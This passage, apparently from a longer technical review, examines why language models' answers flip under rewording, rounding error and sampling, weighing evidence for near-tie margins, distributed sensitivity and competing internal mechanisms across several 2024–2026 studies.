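The arrows show the change after the swap. Overlap is the number of questions a model answered correctly under both framings, divided by the number it answered correctly under at least one. The overlap and accuracy figures together imply that the models originally got about 18% to 21% of questions right under only one framing. After the swap, they still did so on about 15% to 18%, so most of the inconsistency remained. Some of it may come from the scoring, because Gao and colleagues used two wordings for each framing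 and counted a question as wrong unless both wordings produced the right answer.

These net figures understate how many answers the swap changed. The number of wrong options the model rejected changed on 14% to 27% of questions, depending on the model and test. Increases were more common than decreases, but only barely for Qwen on MMLU (7.25% of questions against 7.17%). For GLM on the medical questions, the figures were 15.2% and 11.4%.

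These results are good evidence that the swapped states affect the answer, but weaker evidence that the states each carry one framing's version of the task. If they did, swapping them should make each prompt perform more like the other. Instead, both prompts improved in all four tests, and both ended up above the better of the two original scores.

The swap may help because it combines two readings of the same question. Voting over both framings without swapping gave Qwen 80.2% on the medical questions, almost the same as the 80.3% in the table. Voting over the swapped runs reached 81.6%, which Gao and colleagues take as a sign that swapping adds something beyond voting.

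The controls replaced the state with zeros or a randomly drawn state, and both changed the response text much more than the swap did. But neither control supplied a second reading of the same question. Swapping states between two wordings that both ask for the correct options would show whether the framing matters or whether any second reading helps.

Distinct internal states may also reflect vocabulary more than the task. *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions* (2026) found that hidden states contain information about how a model will respond to different framings, but that surface wording explains a substantial part of this signal. The rest partly generalized to held-out framings. In the multiple-choice experiment, the states may likewise differ partly because one prompt contains the word "correct" and the other "wrong".

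## The case for sensitivity spread through the network

When Gao and colleagues swapped one internal state between two framings of a question, most of the inconsistency remained. This may be because the cause of a flip is often spread across the network. On this view, a rewording slightly changes the output of almost every attention head and MLP block, later layers may amplify some of these changes, and the answer flips if their total exceeds the margin. This explanation doesn't require two rival mechanisms or a weakly engaged task.

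As a hypothetical example, suppose that a rewording changes what each of GPT-2 small's 156 attention heads and MLP blocks adds to the margin by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 0.1 logits. If the changes are independent, the standard deviation of their total is 0.1 × √156, or about 1.25 logits. This could easily reverse a margin of 1 logit, but a researcher looking for the head responsible would find only many small contributions.

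### A limit on how far an answer can move

Liu and Chu (2026) formalize this view in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*. They treat the layers above a chosen point as a function that takes an internal state h and returns the log-probability of the correct answer. Two prompts with the same meaning produce states h₀ and h₁, which differ by Δh = h₁ − h₀.

The first step is a Taylor expansion, which approximates a curved function by a straight line near one point:

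change in log-probability ≈ g · Δh

Here g is the gradient at h₀. Each entry is the rate at which the log-probability rises as the corresponding coordinate of the state increases. The dot product multiplies each rate by the change in its coordinate and adds the results. The approximation leaves out terms in the square and higher powers of the distance.

A dot product also equals the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. Since a cosine is never larger than 1 or smaller than −1,

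size of the change in log-probability ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖Δh‖

where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient and ‖Δh‖ is the distance between the two states. This is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. With an invented gradient of length 0.1 and a distance of 20, the log-probability can change by at most 2. If the cosine is only 0.05, it changes by 0.1.

The bound concerns the log-probability of one answer, which can fall without a flip if every other option becomes less likely too. To apply the bound to flips, one can replace the log-probability with the margin m and use the margin's gradient, g_m. A flip requires the margin to change by at least m, so it can happen only if

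‖g_m‖ × ‖Δh‖ ≥ m

A small enough bound therefore rules out a flip, but a large bound doesn't mean that one will occur. The inequality also shows that distributed sensitivity and near-ties are compatible, because a smaller change can flip the answer when the margin is smaller.

The bound is approximate because it leaves out terms that may be large when the two states are far apart. Liu and Chu acknowledge this and suggest adding higher-order terms.

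### Whether same-meaning prompts move apart

Liu and Chu measured both parts of the bound in 11 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen1.5 and Llama-3.2 families. The largest had only 4 billion parameters. They took 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets and put every question into 12 templates, such as "Please answer the following question" and "Could you provide a response to the following question".

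In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between prompts with the same meaning rose from nearly 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but the product of distance and gradient increased with depth, as it did in every model and dataset. Liu and Chu contrast this with ResNet, an image classifier that brought pictures of the same kind closer together through most of its layers. They conclude that language models disperse similar inputs instead of clustering them.

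The distances for the two models aren't directly comparable, because only the ResNet vectors were scaled to length 1. That scaling limits any distance to 2, and the language model's distance was 70. If residual stream vectors grow longer with depth, the raw distances between them grow too, even when the angle stays the same. But scale can't explain the whole result, because it would shrink the gradient by the same factor and leave the product of distance and gradient unchanged.

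The position of the state also matters. The paper's notation suggests that h is the state at the last token. If two templates both end in "Answer:", their last states start out almost identical, and attention then brings in information from the rest of the prompt. The distance between them would grow even if no layer amplified differences. A bound near zero in an early layer would also not limit the change in the output, because the two prompts would still differ at other positions.

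There is no baseline distance for prompts with different meanings either. If two different questions end up 200 apart, a distance of 70 between two versions of the same question would still be a kind of clustering.

#### Removing the distance

To test whether the distance causes the sensitivity, Liu and Chu patched in the state from the reworded prompt at a chosen layer, which reduces the distance there to zero. In Qwen1.5-4B on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, changing the template without patching changed the log-probability of the correct answer by 2.49 on average, a factor of 12 in probability. Patching a quarter of the way through the network reduced the change to 1.66, patching halfway reduced it to 1.06, and patching at three quarters reduced it to 0.73. The same pattern appeared in all 11 models and all four multiple-choice datasets.

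These results are good evidence that the replaced state carries much of the wording's effect, but weaker evidence that dispersion is the cause. Making part of two computations identical will usually make their outputs more alike, and a later replacement leaves fewer layers for them to diverge again. The results would look similar if two rival mechanisms produced the effect and both acted through that state.

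Some of the twelvefold change may also be unrelated to how the model ranks the options. Several templates end right after the last option, without "Answer:" or a request for a letter. A model may then continue with something other than a letter, which lowers the probability of the correct letter along with all the others.

#### Larger distances and more inconsistent answers

Liu and Chu also compared the bound with PromptSensiScore, an existing measure of inconsistency. For each question, it is the share of template pairs in which the model is right with one template and wrong with the other. If a model answers correctly with 9 of 12 templates, 27 of the 66 pairs disagree, so the score for that question is 0.41. The final score is the average over all questions.

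Within each model family, a larger average bound was associated with a higher PromptSensiScore. The abstract describes the correlation as strong, but the paper only plots it with fitted lines and gives no coefficient. Each family has only two or three model sizes. The comparison uses averages for whole models, so it can't identify which questions will flip. The score may also partly reflect how confident each model is.

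The type of rewording also affected the distance. Typing errors usually moved the states furthest, followed by formatting slips such as extra spaces, and then paraphrases. Moving the instructions from the end of the prompt to the beginning had a larger effect than changing a few words. However, the main text and the appendix are inconsistent on whether reordering or replacing words with synonyms matters more. If distance determines flips, typing errors should cause more flips than paraphrases, but this part of the study measured only distances.

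### How much small differences grow

A more direct test of amplification is to follow very small changes through the layers. In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Farid (2026) measured how much each layer of two small Pythia models can stretch a change in the layer's most sensitive direction. After correcting for growth in the norm of the residual stream, Farid found that training raised the average stretch per layer in Pythia-160M from a factor of about 1.8 to almost 9.

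However, the changes that one layer stretches most are often not the ones that the next layer stretches most. On a logarithmic scale, the stretch of the whole trained network was only 22% of the sum for its separate layers, compared with 52% before training. Farid used eight prompts and contexts of 16 tokens, so the exact figures may not apply to larger models or longer prompts.

*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) provides similar evidence from a larger model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the effect of a small change on the final state depends almost entirely on about seven of 4,096 input directions. This makes it a problem to use the Taylor bound as a prediction, because the bound assumes that the whole change is in the direction that affects the answer most. A rewording could move the state a long way in other directions without changing the answer much.

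In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) added tiny random changes to the input vectors of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. The changes grew rapidly in the first few layers, stayed about the same size through the middle layers and shrank in the last ones. The same pattern appeared in a model with 3.8 billion parameters.

Over a long response, the disturbed and undisturbed runs produced the same tokens for a while in about 90% of cases, even though their internal states differed slightly. Then they chose different tokens, and the rest of the text diverged quickly. The model decoded greedily, so the leading tokens must have been close enough at that point for a tiny disturbance to reverse their order. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) also connects the growth of differences with near-ties. Its theoretical result, for a model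 whose average predicted token is fed back as input, rules out chaos at low temperature as long as the margin between the top two tokens stays away from zero.

Small differences therefore don't simply grow from layer to layer until the answer changes. But an ordinary rewording is a much larger disturbance than the ones Jaca and colleagues used, so it can flip an answer with less amplification.

### Flips on arithmetic problems

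In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) looked for the internal causes of actual flips. They altered 677 word problems from GSM8K, replacing the characters' names in 341 and changing the format of the numbers in the other 336, such as "$5" to "5 dollars". They ran three instruction-tuned models on both versions with greedy decoding, and counted a flip when a model solved the original problem but not the altered one.

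| Model | Flips overall | After changing names | After changing number format | Flips fixed by patching | Flips fixed by removing an MLP block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 45.1% | 27.3% | 63.1% | 3 of 60 | 21 of 60 |
| Llama-3-8B | 33.5% | 23.5% | 43.8% | 43 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% | 18.2% | 39.6% | 0 of 60 | 29 of 60 |

Han and colleagues conclude that flips have a localized cause in Llama-3 but a more widely spread one in Mistral and Qwen. Whether this holds depends on how they counted the flips and what the interventions did.

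#### Are the flip rates too high?

The paper's repair experiments list 305 flips for Mistral and 195 for Qwen, which are 45.1% and 28.8% of all 677 pairs. (The 222 flips listed for Llama-3 give 32.8%, slightly less than the reported 33.5%.) The denominator therefore includes problems that a model failed in their original wording, which can't count as flips. The rates would be higher as a share of originally correct answers, but readers can't calculate them because the paper doesn't report the original accuracy.

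The 63.1% rate for Mistral seems implausibly high as a measure of failed reasoning. If the model had solved 75% of the original problems, it would have lost 84% of its correct answers just because "$5" became "5 dollars".

Answer extraction may explain part of this. The prompt told the models to put the final answer after four hash signs, but the paper doesn't describe how the software read that answer or compared it with the correct one. A model that reads "5 dollars" may write "18 dollars" instead of "18", and a strict comparison would mark the longer version wrong. This would inflate the rate mainly for changes in number format, where all three models had their highest rates. It is less likely to explain the flips after name changes, although a response without the hash signs could also be marked wrong.

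#### What the patching results mean

For 60 flips per model, Han and colleagues patched one layer at a time, inserting states from the original problem at what they call "diverging token positions". If these are the positions of the changed names or numbers, a patch in an early layer should nearly recreate the original problem, which the model had solved, so almost every flip should disappear. In Qwen, none of the 60 flips disappeared, which suggests that the patch did something else.

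The patched positions may have been misaligned. "$5" and "5 dollars" may contain different numbers of tokens, which would shift every later position, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers matched positions. The patch may also have come too late. The analysis focuses on the token that gives the answer, and by then the model may already have written several wrong steps that the patch does not remove.

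The high recovery rate in Llama-3 is also difficult to interpret. The model has 32 layers, and a successful patch in any one of them was apparently enough to count a flip as recovered. If each patch had a 4% chance of restoring the right answer by luck, and the layers were independent, 73% of flips would recover, which is close to the reported 43 out of 60 (72%). The layers are not independent, so luck would probably produce fewer recoveries, but the calculation shows why the experiment needed a control with patches from unrelated problems.

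The ablation results make luck a more serious concern. Setting the output of a single MLP block to zero fixed 46 of the 60 flips in Llama-3, slightly more than patching did. Since a zero contains no information about the original problem, many of these answers seem to have changed in response to almost any disturbance, as near-ties would. Zero-ablation can also push later layers far outside their normal range, a limitation that Han and colleagues acknowledge. A useful control would zero the same blocks on problems the model solved in both versions and count how many correct answers were lost.

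They did not measure margins, so the difference between models has at least two possible explanations. Llama-3's flips may have had a more localized cause, or its answers may have been closer to a tie and easier to change back. Recording the margin at the first token where the two responses differed would help tell these explanations apart.

Failed patching would not rule out competition even if the procedure worked perfectly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that recall leads copying by 0.4 logits, and a rewording strengthens copying by 0.1 in each of ten layers. The margin falls from 0.4 to −0.6, and restoring the original output of any one layer raises it only to −0.5, so the flip remains. The cause is spread across the network, but it is still competition between two mechanisms. To rule out competition, a researcher would have to restore all the components of one mechanism together.

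Han and colleagues also tried to repair the flips by adding a correction vector, which fixed 12.2% of them in Llama-3, 7.2% in Qwen and 5.2% in Mistral. They regard this as confirming their three categories, which are localized, entangled and distributed. But each category contains only one model, so any other difference between the models could have produced the same order.

#### The Cascading Amplification Index

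To measure whether differences grow, Han and colleagues applied the logit lens to both versions of each problem and calculated how much the two sets of token probabilities differed at each layer. Their Cascading Amplification Index is the share of layer-to-layer steps, counted from the first layer where the top tokens disagree, in which this difference increases. If 20 steps remain after that layer and the difference increases in 12 of them, the index is 0.6.

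The index counts increases regardless of size, so twelve tiny increases raise it more than one very large increase does. In Qwen, the average was 0.500 for flips and 0.472 for other pairs, so even when the answer flipped, the difference decreased about as often as it increased. In Mistral, the averages were further apart, at 0.616 and 0.545.

The researchers used the AUC to measure how well the index predicts flips. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen pair that flipped has a higher index than a randomly chosen pair that did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The index reached 0.679 in Mistral, 0.593 in Llama-3 and 0.560 in Qwen. In Qwen, the first layer of disagreement alone predicted flips slightly better than the index (0.605).

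Even this modest success may be partly circular. If the researchers computed the index at the answer token, a flipped pair would almost always end with different probabilities there, because its answers differ. That difference would have to grow somewhere before the last layer, whatever caused the flip. Predicting flips from the prompt alone, before the model writes its answer, would avoid this problem.

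### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from rigid scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates each, using greedy decoding. For multiple-choice questions, the conventional method compared the probabilities that the four open models assigned to the options. In the alternative, a model wrote its answer and another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged whether it matched the correct one.

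With the conventional method, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points, compared with 0.5 points with the judge. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judge, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation and may be a misprint for 1.7.) Guessing among four options would score 25%, which suggests that the conventional method failed on some templates.

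The argument does not depend on the judge. On mathematics problems, a program that matched equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's. This is a good reason for caution about the flip rates in *Fragile Reasoning*, where a similar program could have checked whether "18 dollars" and "18" were the same answer.

On multiple-choice questions, however, the two methods differ in more than scoring, because the conventional one reads the probabilities of the options directly while the other lets the model write freely. A similar change of format removed most of the effect of added words in Shimgekar and colleagues' study. A model might have an unstable preference at the first token but reach a stable answer after writing more. The conventional method would then measure a real sensitivity that most users wouldn't notice.

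Judges can be unreliable too. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that paraphrasing a judge's instructions can change its verdicts and sometimes reverses the ranking of models. *JudgeSense* (2026) reports that a judge may also give different verdicts on the same prompt. These problems are less serious for Hua and colleagues, whose judge only had to compare each response with a reference answer. A second judge gave similar results on ARC Challenge, and the verdicts mostly agreed with those of three human graders.

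The human grading is also the best evidence against the strongest version of Hua and colleagues' argument. Graders checked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, with each question asked in all 12 templates. The model was either right every time or wrong every time on only 73% of the questions, and on 52% of those from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Hua and colleagues take these figures as a sign that templates matter little, but correctness changed at least once on more than a quarter of the questions.

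Stable accuracy can hide these changes. Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC Challenge hardly varied under the judge, but the graders found that its correctness changed on 14% of the sampled questions.

The 27% figure overstates how often a single rewording matters, since each question was tested with 12 templates. If only one template gave a different result on a question, 11 of the 66 pairs of templates would disagree. If the templates split evenly, 36 would. Two randomly chosen templates would therefore differ in correctness on roughly 4.5% to 15% of the questions. Some of these differences may have causes other than wording, because the mathematics templates also used different worked examples, but the figures also leave out changes from one wrong answer to another.

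## Near-ties from rounding and sampling

When rounding error alone makes two greedy runs of the same prompt diverge, the leading tokens must have been almost tied at that point. This supports the idea that a near-tie is enough for a flip, whatever caused the near-tie, which is a simpler explanation than those discussed so far. Competing mechanisms might have canceled each other out, or the two tokens might have been equally natural ways to continue the sentence.

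### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most numbers with a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,230, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, 1,230 + 4 is 1,234, which rounds to 1,230, and adding the second 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,230 + 8 is 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

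The same thing happens in BF16, a 16-bit number format that many models run in. Between 1 and 2, BF16 numbers are 1/128 apart, or about 0.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 0.0016 + 0.0027 + 1.0 comes to 1.0078 from left to right, but to exactly 1 if the computer adds 1.0 before 0.0027. In FP32, a 32-bit format with much smaller gaps between numbers, both orders give the same result.

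A transformer adds up long lists of products in every layer, and a GPU divides this work among many cores. The order of addition can depend on the batch size, which is the number of prompts the GPU processes together. Each core can compute whole sums when the batch is large, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum into pieces and combine the partial results. The type or number of GPUs can also change how the software divides the sums.

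*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, identifies varying batch size as the main reason public AI services give inconsistent results at temperature 0. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the service, and it can change the order in which numbers are added. Yuan and colleagues instead attribute the changing order to the timing of parallel threads. Thinking Machines disputes this, because a GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gets identical results. Both explanations trace the differences to rounding, so the disagreement has little bearing on what we can infer about the model from a flip.

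### Runs that should have been identical

Yuan and colleagues ran four models in 12 configurations, which varied the type of GPU (two types), the number of GPUs (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32). The prompts, weights and greedy decoding stayed the same. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points. FP16 is another 16-bit format, with smaller steps than BF16.

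| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The top two models are reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. AIME'24 is a mathematics competition with only 30 problems, so 9.15 points is nearly three problems. If a model had a 50% chance of answering each problem correctly, independently in each configuration, the standard deviation of its score would be √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points. The model surely did not have a 50% chance on every problem, so 9.15 may be too high, as an estimate from 12 configurations could easily be, but the contrast with FP32 is clear.

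There is also good evidence that rounding during the calculation causes the divergence. Yuan and colleagues stored the weights in BF16 but did all the arithmetic in FP32. On MATH500, fewer than 3.4% of responses then diverged between configurations, compared with more than 90% when DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B ran entirely in BF16.

Those 90% are differences in the text, many of which may not have changed the answer. The accuracy figures don't show how many answers flipped, because changes from right to wrong cancel out changes from wrong to right. Even if a fifth of the 500 problems were coin tosses, the standard deviation in accuracy would be only 1 percentage point, about what the table shows.

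Rounding has little effect on how often the model is right overall. When Yuan and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each AIME problem from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and averaged the results, the standard deviation of accuracy across six configurations was 0.37 points in BF16 and 0.74 in FP32. This variation is probably just sampling randomness. Under greedy decoding, then, rounding mainly affects which of its possible responses the model writes.

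### How close is a near-tie?

Yuan and colleagues give the probabilities at one point where two BF16 runs diverged. In one run, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%. In the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities gives the margin of "know" over "have", which was

ln(0.4975 / 0.4391) ≈ 0.125

in the first run and about −0.0002 in the second.

Between 16 and 32, BF16 can represent only multiples of 0.125. If the two logits were in that range, which the paper doesn't report, a single rounding step in one of them would account for the change. Rounding can also create a tie. For example, logits of 19.97 and 20.05 both become 20 in BF16.

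Even a very small disturbance can therefore reverse a margin of 0.125. By comparison, adding "Consider" to a false statement probably moved many of GPT-2 small's margins by more than 2 logits in Campregher and colleagues' experiments. Sampling reverses near-ties far more often than rounding does. At temperature 1, two samples taken at this point would differ more than half the time, even without rounding error.

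#### Which probabilities vary

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how rounding affects token probabilities. They tested Gemma3-12B, Llama3.2-11B, Qwen3-VL-8B and DeepSeek-Qwen3-8B on ten MMLU questions. They ran each question 50 times in every setup, in batches of 2 to 16 with other randomly chosen questions. They compared the runs only up to the first token that differed, so every comparison used the same preceding text.

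Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 (0.2 and 0.8 in the body of the paper) varied noticeably from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 hardly changed. The logits varied about equally at all probabilities, so the pattern comes from the softmax function. With only two possible tokens, increasing one token's logit by 0.125 relative to the other's raises its probability from 50% to 53%, but only from 99% to 99.1%.

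This range is much wider than the one in which greedy decoding would flip. If one token has a probability of 80% and its only alternative has 20%, the margin is 1.39, 11 times the change in Yuan and colleagues' example. Rounding might change the 80% slightly, but it is very unlikely to reverse the order of the two tokens.

The size of the variation was similar in all four models, on four types of hardware, and in versions of Gemma3 from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues therefore suggest that some models are less consistent because more of their token choices are near-ties or because their responses are longer, which gives them more chances to flip. This fits the near-tie explanation well.

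The study used only ten English questions and BF16 on a single GPU, and it did not measure final answers. It found more variation in larger batches, whereas Yuan and colleagues found more in smaller ones. The relationship between batch size and rounding error may depend on the software and hardware.

### How one token redirects a long response

Once one run has written "know" and the other "have", later tokens depend on different text, so the responses can keep diverging without further rounding errors. One response might start from a known formula and the other from the numbers in the problem, and only one of these approaches might lead to the right answer.

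Rounding also has more chances to change a token in a longer response. Suppose rounding changes one token in 10,000. A response of 500 tokens then has about a 5% chance of containing a change, and a response of 10,000 tokens has a 63% chance. This may be why reasoning models were the least consistent on AIME'24. The length of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's response to a given problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens, compared with 211 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Part of that difference comes from the length limits, which were 32,768 tokens for the reasoning models and 2,048 for the others.

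#### How often does one token change the answer?

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) went through GPT-3.5 responses token by token to find out which tokens matter. At each position, they tried every alternative with a probability of at least 5%, sampled 30 continuations and recorded the final answers. They looked for change points, where the mix of final answers shifted abruptly.

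With about 30 questions per task, at least one change point appeared in 27% of responses on GSM8K, 43% on MMLU and 32% on HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts. The share ranged from 0% on a simple coin-flip task to 63% on a task of joining the last letters of names. A change point may leave the most likely answer unchanged, so these percentages are not flip rates.

In one HotpotQA response, the most likely final answer was the correct one, the actress Robin Tunney, until the 34th token. There the model wrote "Mia" instead of "Robin", and nearly all continuations then ended with Mia Sara. Even a token that looks like a matter of style can affect the answer. In a mathematics problem, the most likely answer was $3,528 if the next token was an opening parenthesis and $504 if it was "by".

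GPT-3.5 is an old model, and estimates from 30 continuations per alternative are quite noisy. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis with 200 continuations on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a reasoning model of similar size. With more continuations, the curves became smooth except at a few sharp forks, which showed that most of the fluctuation from token to token was sampling noise. Their analysis of large forks started from 100 MMLU questions and used 35 with a jump of more than 15 percentage points between neighboring positions, and 21 with a jump of more than 20.

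In the new study, two separate estimates of the same distribution differed by about 4.5 percentage points on average. Since noise shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, the difference would be about 11 points with 30 continuations. That much noise could explain many of the smaller fluctuations in the GPT-3.5 data, but not a collapse like the one after "Mia".

#### Tokens that trigger failure

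In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) searched for "cliff tokens", single tokens that sharply lower the chance of reaching the right answer. They collected one response from each of seven models to each of 230 mathematics problems and sampled 64 continuations from every position. Of the 1,610 responses, 358 (22%) contained at least one cliff token. About a third of those still ended with the right answer, often because the model corrected a mistake.

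In a separate test, the researchers sampled new continuations of the wrong responses. On grade-school problems, Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer 60% of the time when it continued from just before the first cliff token, compared with 23% when it continued from just after it. This is good evidence that one token can determine whether a response succeeds.

The paper also reports that 9% to 48% of cliff tokens, depending on the model, had a predicted probability of over 99%. These cases are probably false alarms, so they don't show that answers can often collapse without a near-tie between tokens. When a token has a probability of over 99%, almost all continuations from just before it include it. Generating that token can therefore lower the chance of success by at most 1 percentage point, but the smallest drop that counted as a cliff was 18 points.

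Noise could easily produce such cases. If the true chance of success is 50%, estimates from 64 continuations will drop far enough by luck alone at roughly one token in 300, and many responses are longer than 300 tokens.

The other cliff tokens are more credible. In Llama-3.1-8B, 53% of them were sampled even though another token ranked higher. Greedy decoding would not have chosen those tokens, so these failures are the clearest examples of sampling making a response go wrong.

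Even a real turning point may matter less than it seems. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) compared continuing from a partial solution with restarting from the question, using the same total number of tokens. With that many tokens, a fresh start could almost always reach the states that looked like turning points. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) also found that in about half of multiple-choice examples, the model's answer never changed during its reasoning.

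### Close calls that don't matter

Some researchers call any token a "forking token" if the model was highly uncertain about it. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) used the term for the minority of tokens with high entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the candidates. But a model can be uncertain about a token without being uncertain about the answer. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives an example where the leading candidates are "company" and "company's". In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025), fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens had a role in planning the solution.

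Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CreditFilter*, separate the two kinds of uncertainty mathematically. They define a token's forking value as the variance in the chance of success over the possible next tokens, and show that

forking value = C × κ

C is the probability that two independent draws of the next token differ. It equals 1 minus the sum of the squared token probabilities. κ measures how much differing draws affect the chance of success. It is half the average squared difference in that chance when two draws differ.

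For "know" and "have", C is about 0.56. If the model would reach the right answer equally often after either word, κ is 0, and the choice between them doesn't affect accuracy, however close it is. In a hypothetical case where the model would succeed 90% of the time after "know" and 30% after "have", κ for those two words alone is ½ × 0.6², or 0.18.

In Qwen3-8B-Base, the average κ was about the same across most levels of uncertainty, but around six times higher for the most uncertain 0.25% of tokens in a response. These tokens therefore tend to be more consequential, but for most tokens, C is a weak predictor of κ.

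Connecting words such as "wait" and "thus" are a difficult intermediate case. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, separated uncertainty about connecting words and formatting from uncertainty about content. Connecting words and formatting made up 26% to 41% of the most uncertain fifth of tokens in models trained on mathematics or on the output of a reasoning model, but 3% or less in GPT-2 and Pythia. However, the choice of connecting word can also affect the reasoning. In one reasoning model, it carried 0.81 nats of information about the next content word, slightly more than the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question.

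### What made the tie?

These studies show that near-ties flip and that a flipped token sometimes changes the final answer, but not that rival mechanisms produced the ties. The other candidates in Yuan and colleagues' example included "need" and "'m", so the preceding word was presumably "I", and both "I know" and "I have" are ordinary ways to continue. Some components must have raised the logit of each word, but that is true of any two plausible words. The competition account requires identifiable mechanisms that favor different answers to the question, and "know" and "have" are not answers.

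The choice between "Mia" and "Robin" is a better candidate for competition between mechanisms, because each name leads directly to an answer. But both names could come from the same process of recalling actresses, with neither fact memorized well. The analysis of GPT-3.5 used only its outputs and token probabilities, which can't distinguish strong competition between the names from weak evidence for both.

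The FP32 experiments can't separate them either. More precise arithmetic removes most of the rounding error but leaves the model's weights and the prompt unchanged. If recall and copying were evenly matched in BF16, they would still be almost evenly matched in FP32, but the model would give the same answer each time. If flips disappear in FP32, that is good evidence that rounding triggered them, but not evidence for or against competition.

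Rounding also can't explain the larger effects of rewording, such as the change in nearly all of Qwen3-14B's answers about capitals. The competition account may explain those effects, and why some questions have small margins, but a flip at a small margin doesn't establish either point. To show that competition caused a near-tie, defenders of the account have to identify mechanisms that pushed toward each answer and show that the margin would have been much larger if those mechanisms hadn't opposed each other.

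## Whether internal signals predict which answers will flip

If a flip requires a near-tie, the margin should predict which answers are likely to flip. If competition between mechanisms also makes flips more likely, adding a measure of conflict should improve that prediction. Researchers have tested the margin as a predictor several times, mostly with disturbances other than rewording. They have also proposed internal signals of uncertainty and conflict, but usually to detect false answers or to explain which source a model follows.

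### Confidence and the margin

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced PromptSensiScore, the measure of inconsistency that Liu and Chu later used, in *ProSA*. They compared it with confidence, which they defined as the probability of the model's top token, averaged over 12 prompt templates. They tested three models on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and found that confidence fell as inconsistency rose across questions. They conclude that sensitivity to prompts essentially reflects confidence.

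This is weaker evidence than the conclusion suggests. Confidence and inconsistency were both measured on the same 12 templates, so the comparison doesn't show that confidence under one wording predicts whether the answer will change under another. The top probability also doesn't determine the margin between the top two answers. If the top answer has a probability of 50%, the second could have 49% or 5%, giving a logit margin of 0.02 or 2.3.

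Compressing a model gives a cleaner test because the prompt stays the same. Developers often compress a model by quantizing it, which means storing its weights with fewer bits so that it needs less memory. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) tested six quantization methods. Accuracy changed by at most 2 percentage points, but up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or wrong to right. Including changes from one wrong answer to another would raise the number of changed answers on MMLU by 43%.

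Dutta and colleagues measured the gap between the probabilities of the two leading options. For Llama-2-70B on MMLU, this gap averaged 0.76 when the answer was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. One 4-bit quantization method changed 5.0% of the model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones, and answers with a small gap were the most likely to change. The higher rate among wrong answers helps explain why accuracy hardly changed, since some of them became right and offset the right answers that were lost.

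*One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) measures how well the margin predicts flips after conversion to an 8-bit format. For two image classifiers, the AUC was between 0.90 and 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On text, the AUC was at least 0.98. With one classifier and one conversion tool, 84% of the flips were among the 10% of inputs with the smallest margins. Those inputs were therefore about 47 times as likely to flip as the rest.

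The margin stopped predicting flips reliably when a conversion damaged the model's accuracy. It works well only if the disturbance is small compared with most of the margins.

#### When the options change places

Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, used a disturbance closer to rewording. They tested 41 models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, rotating the options so that each appeared once under every letter, and counted a flip when the content of the model's choice changed. A small gap between the two leading options in the original order predicted which questions would flip, with a median AUC of 0.85. This held even among questions that the model got wrong in every order, so the relationship doesn't merely reflect accuracy.

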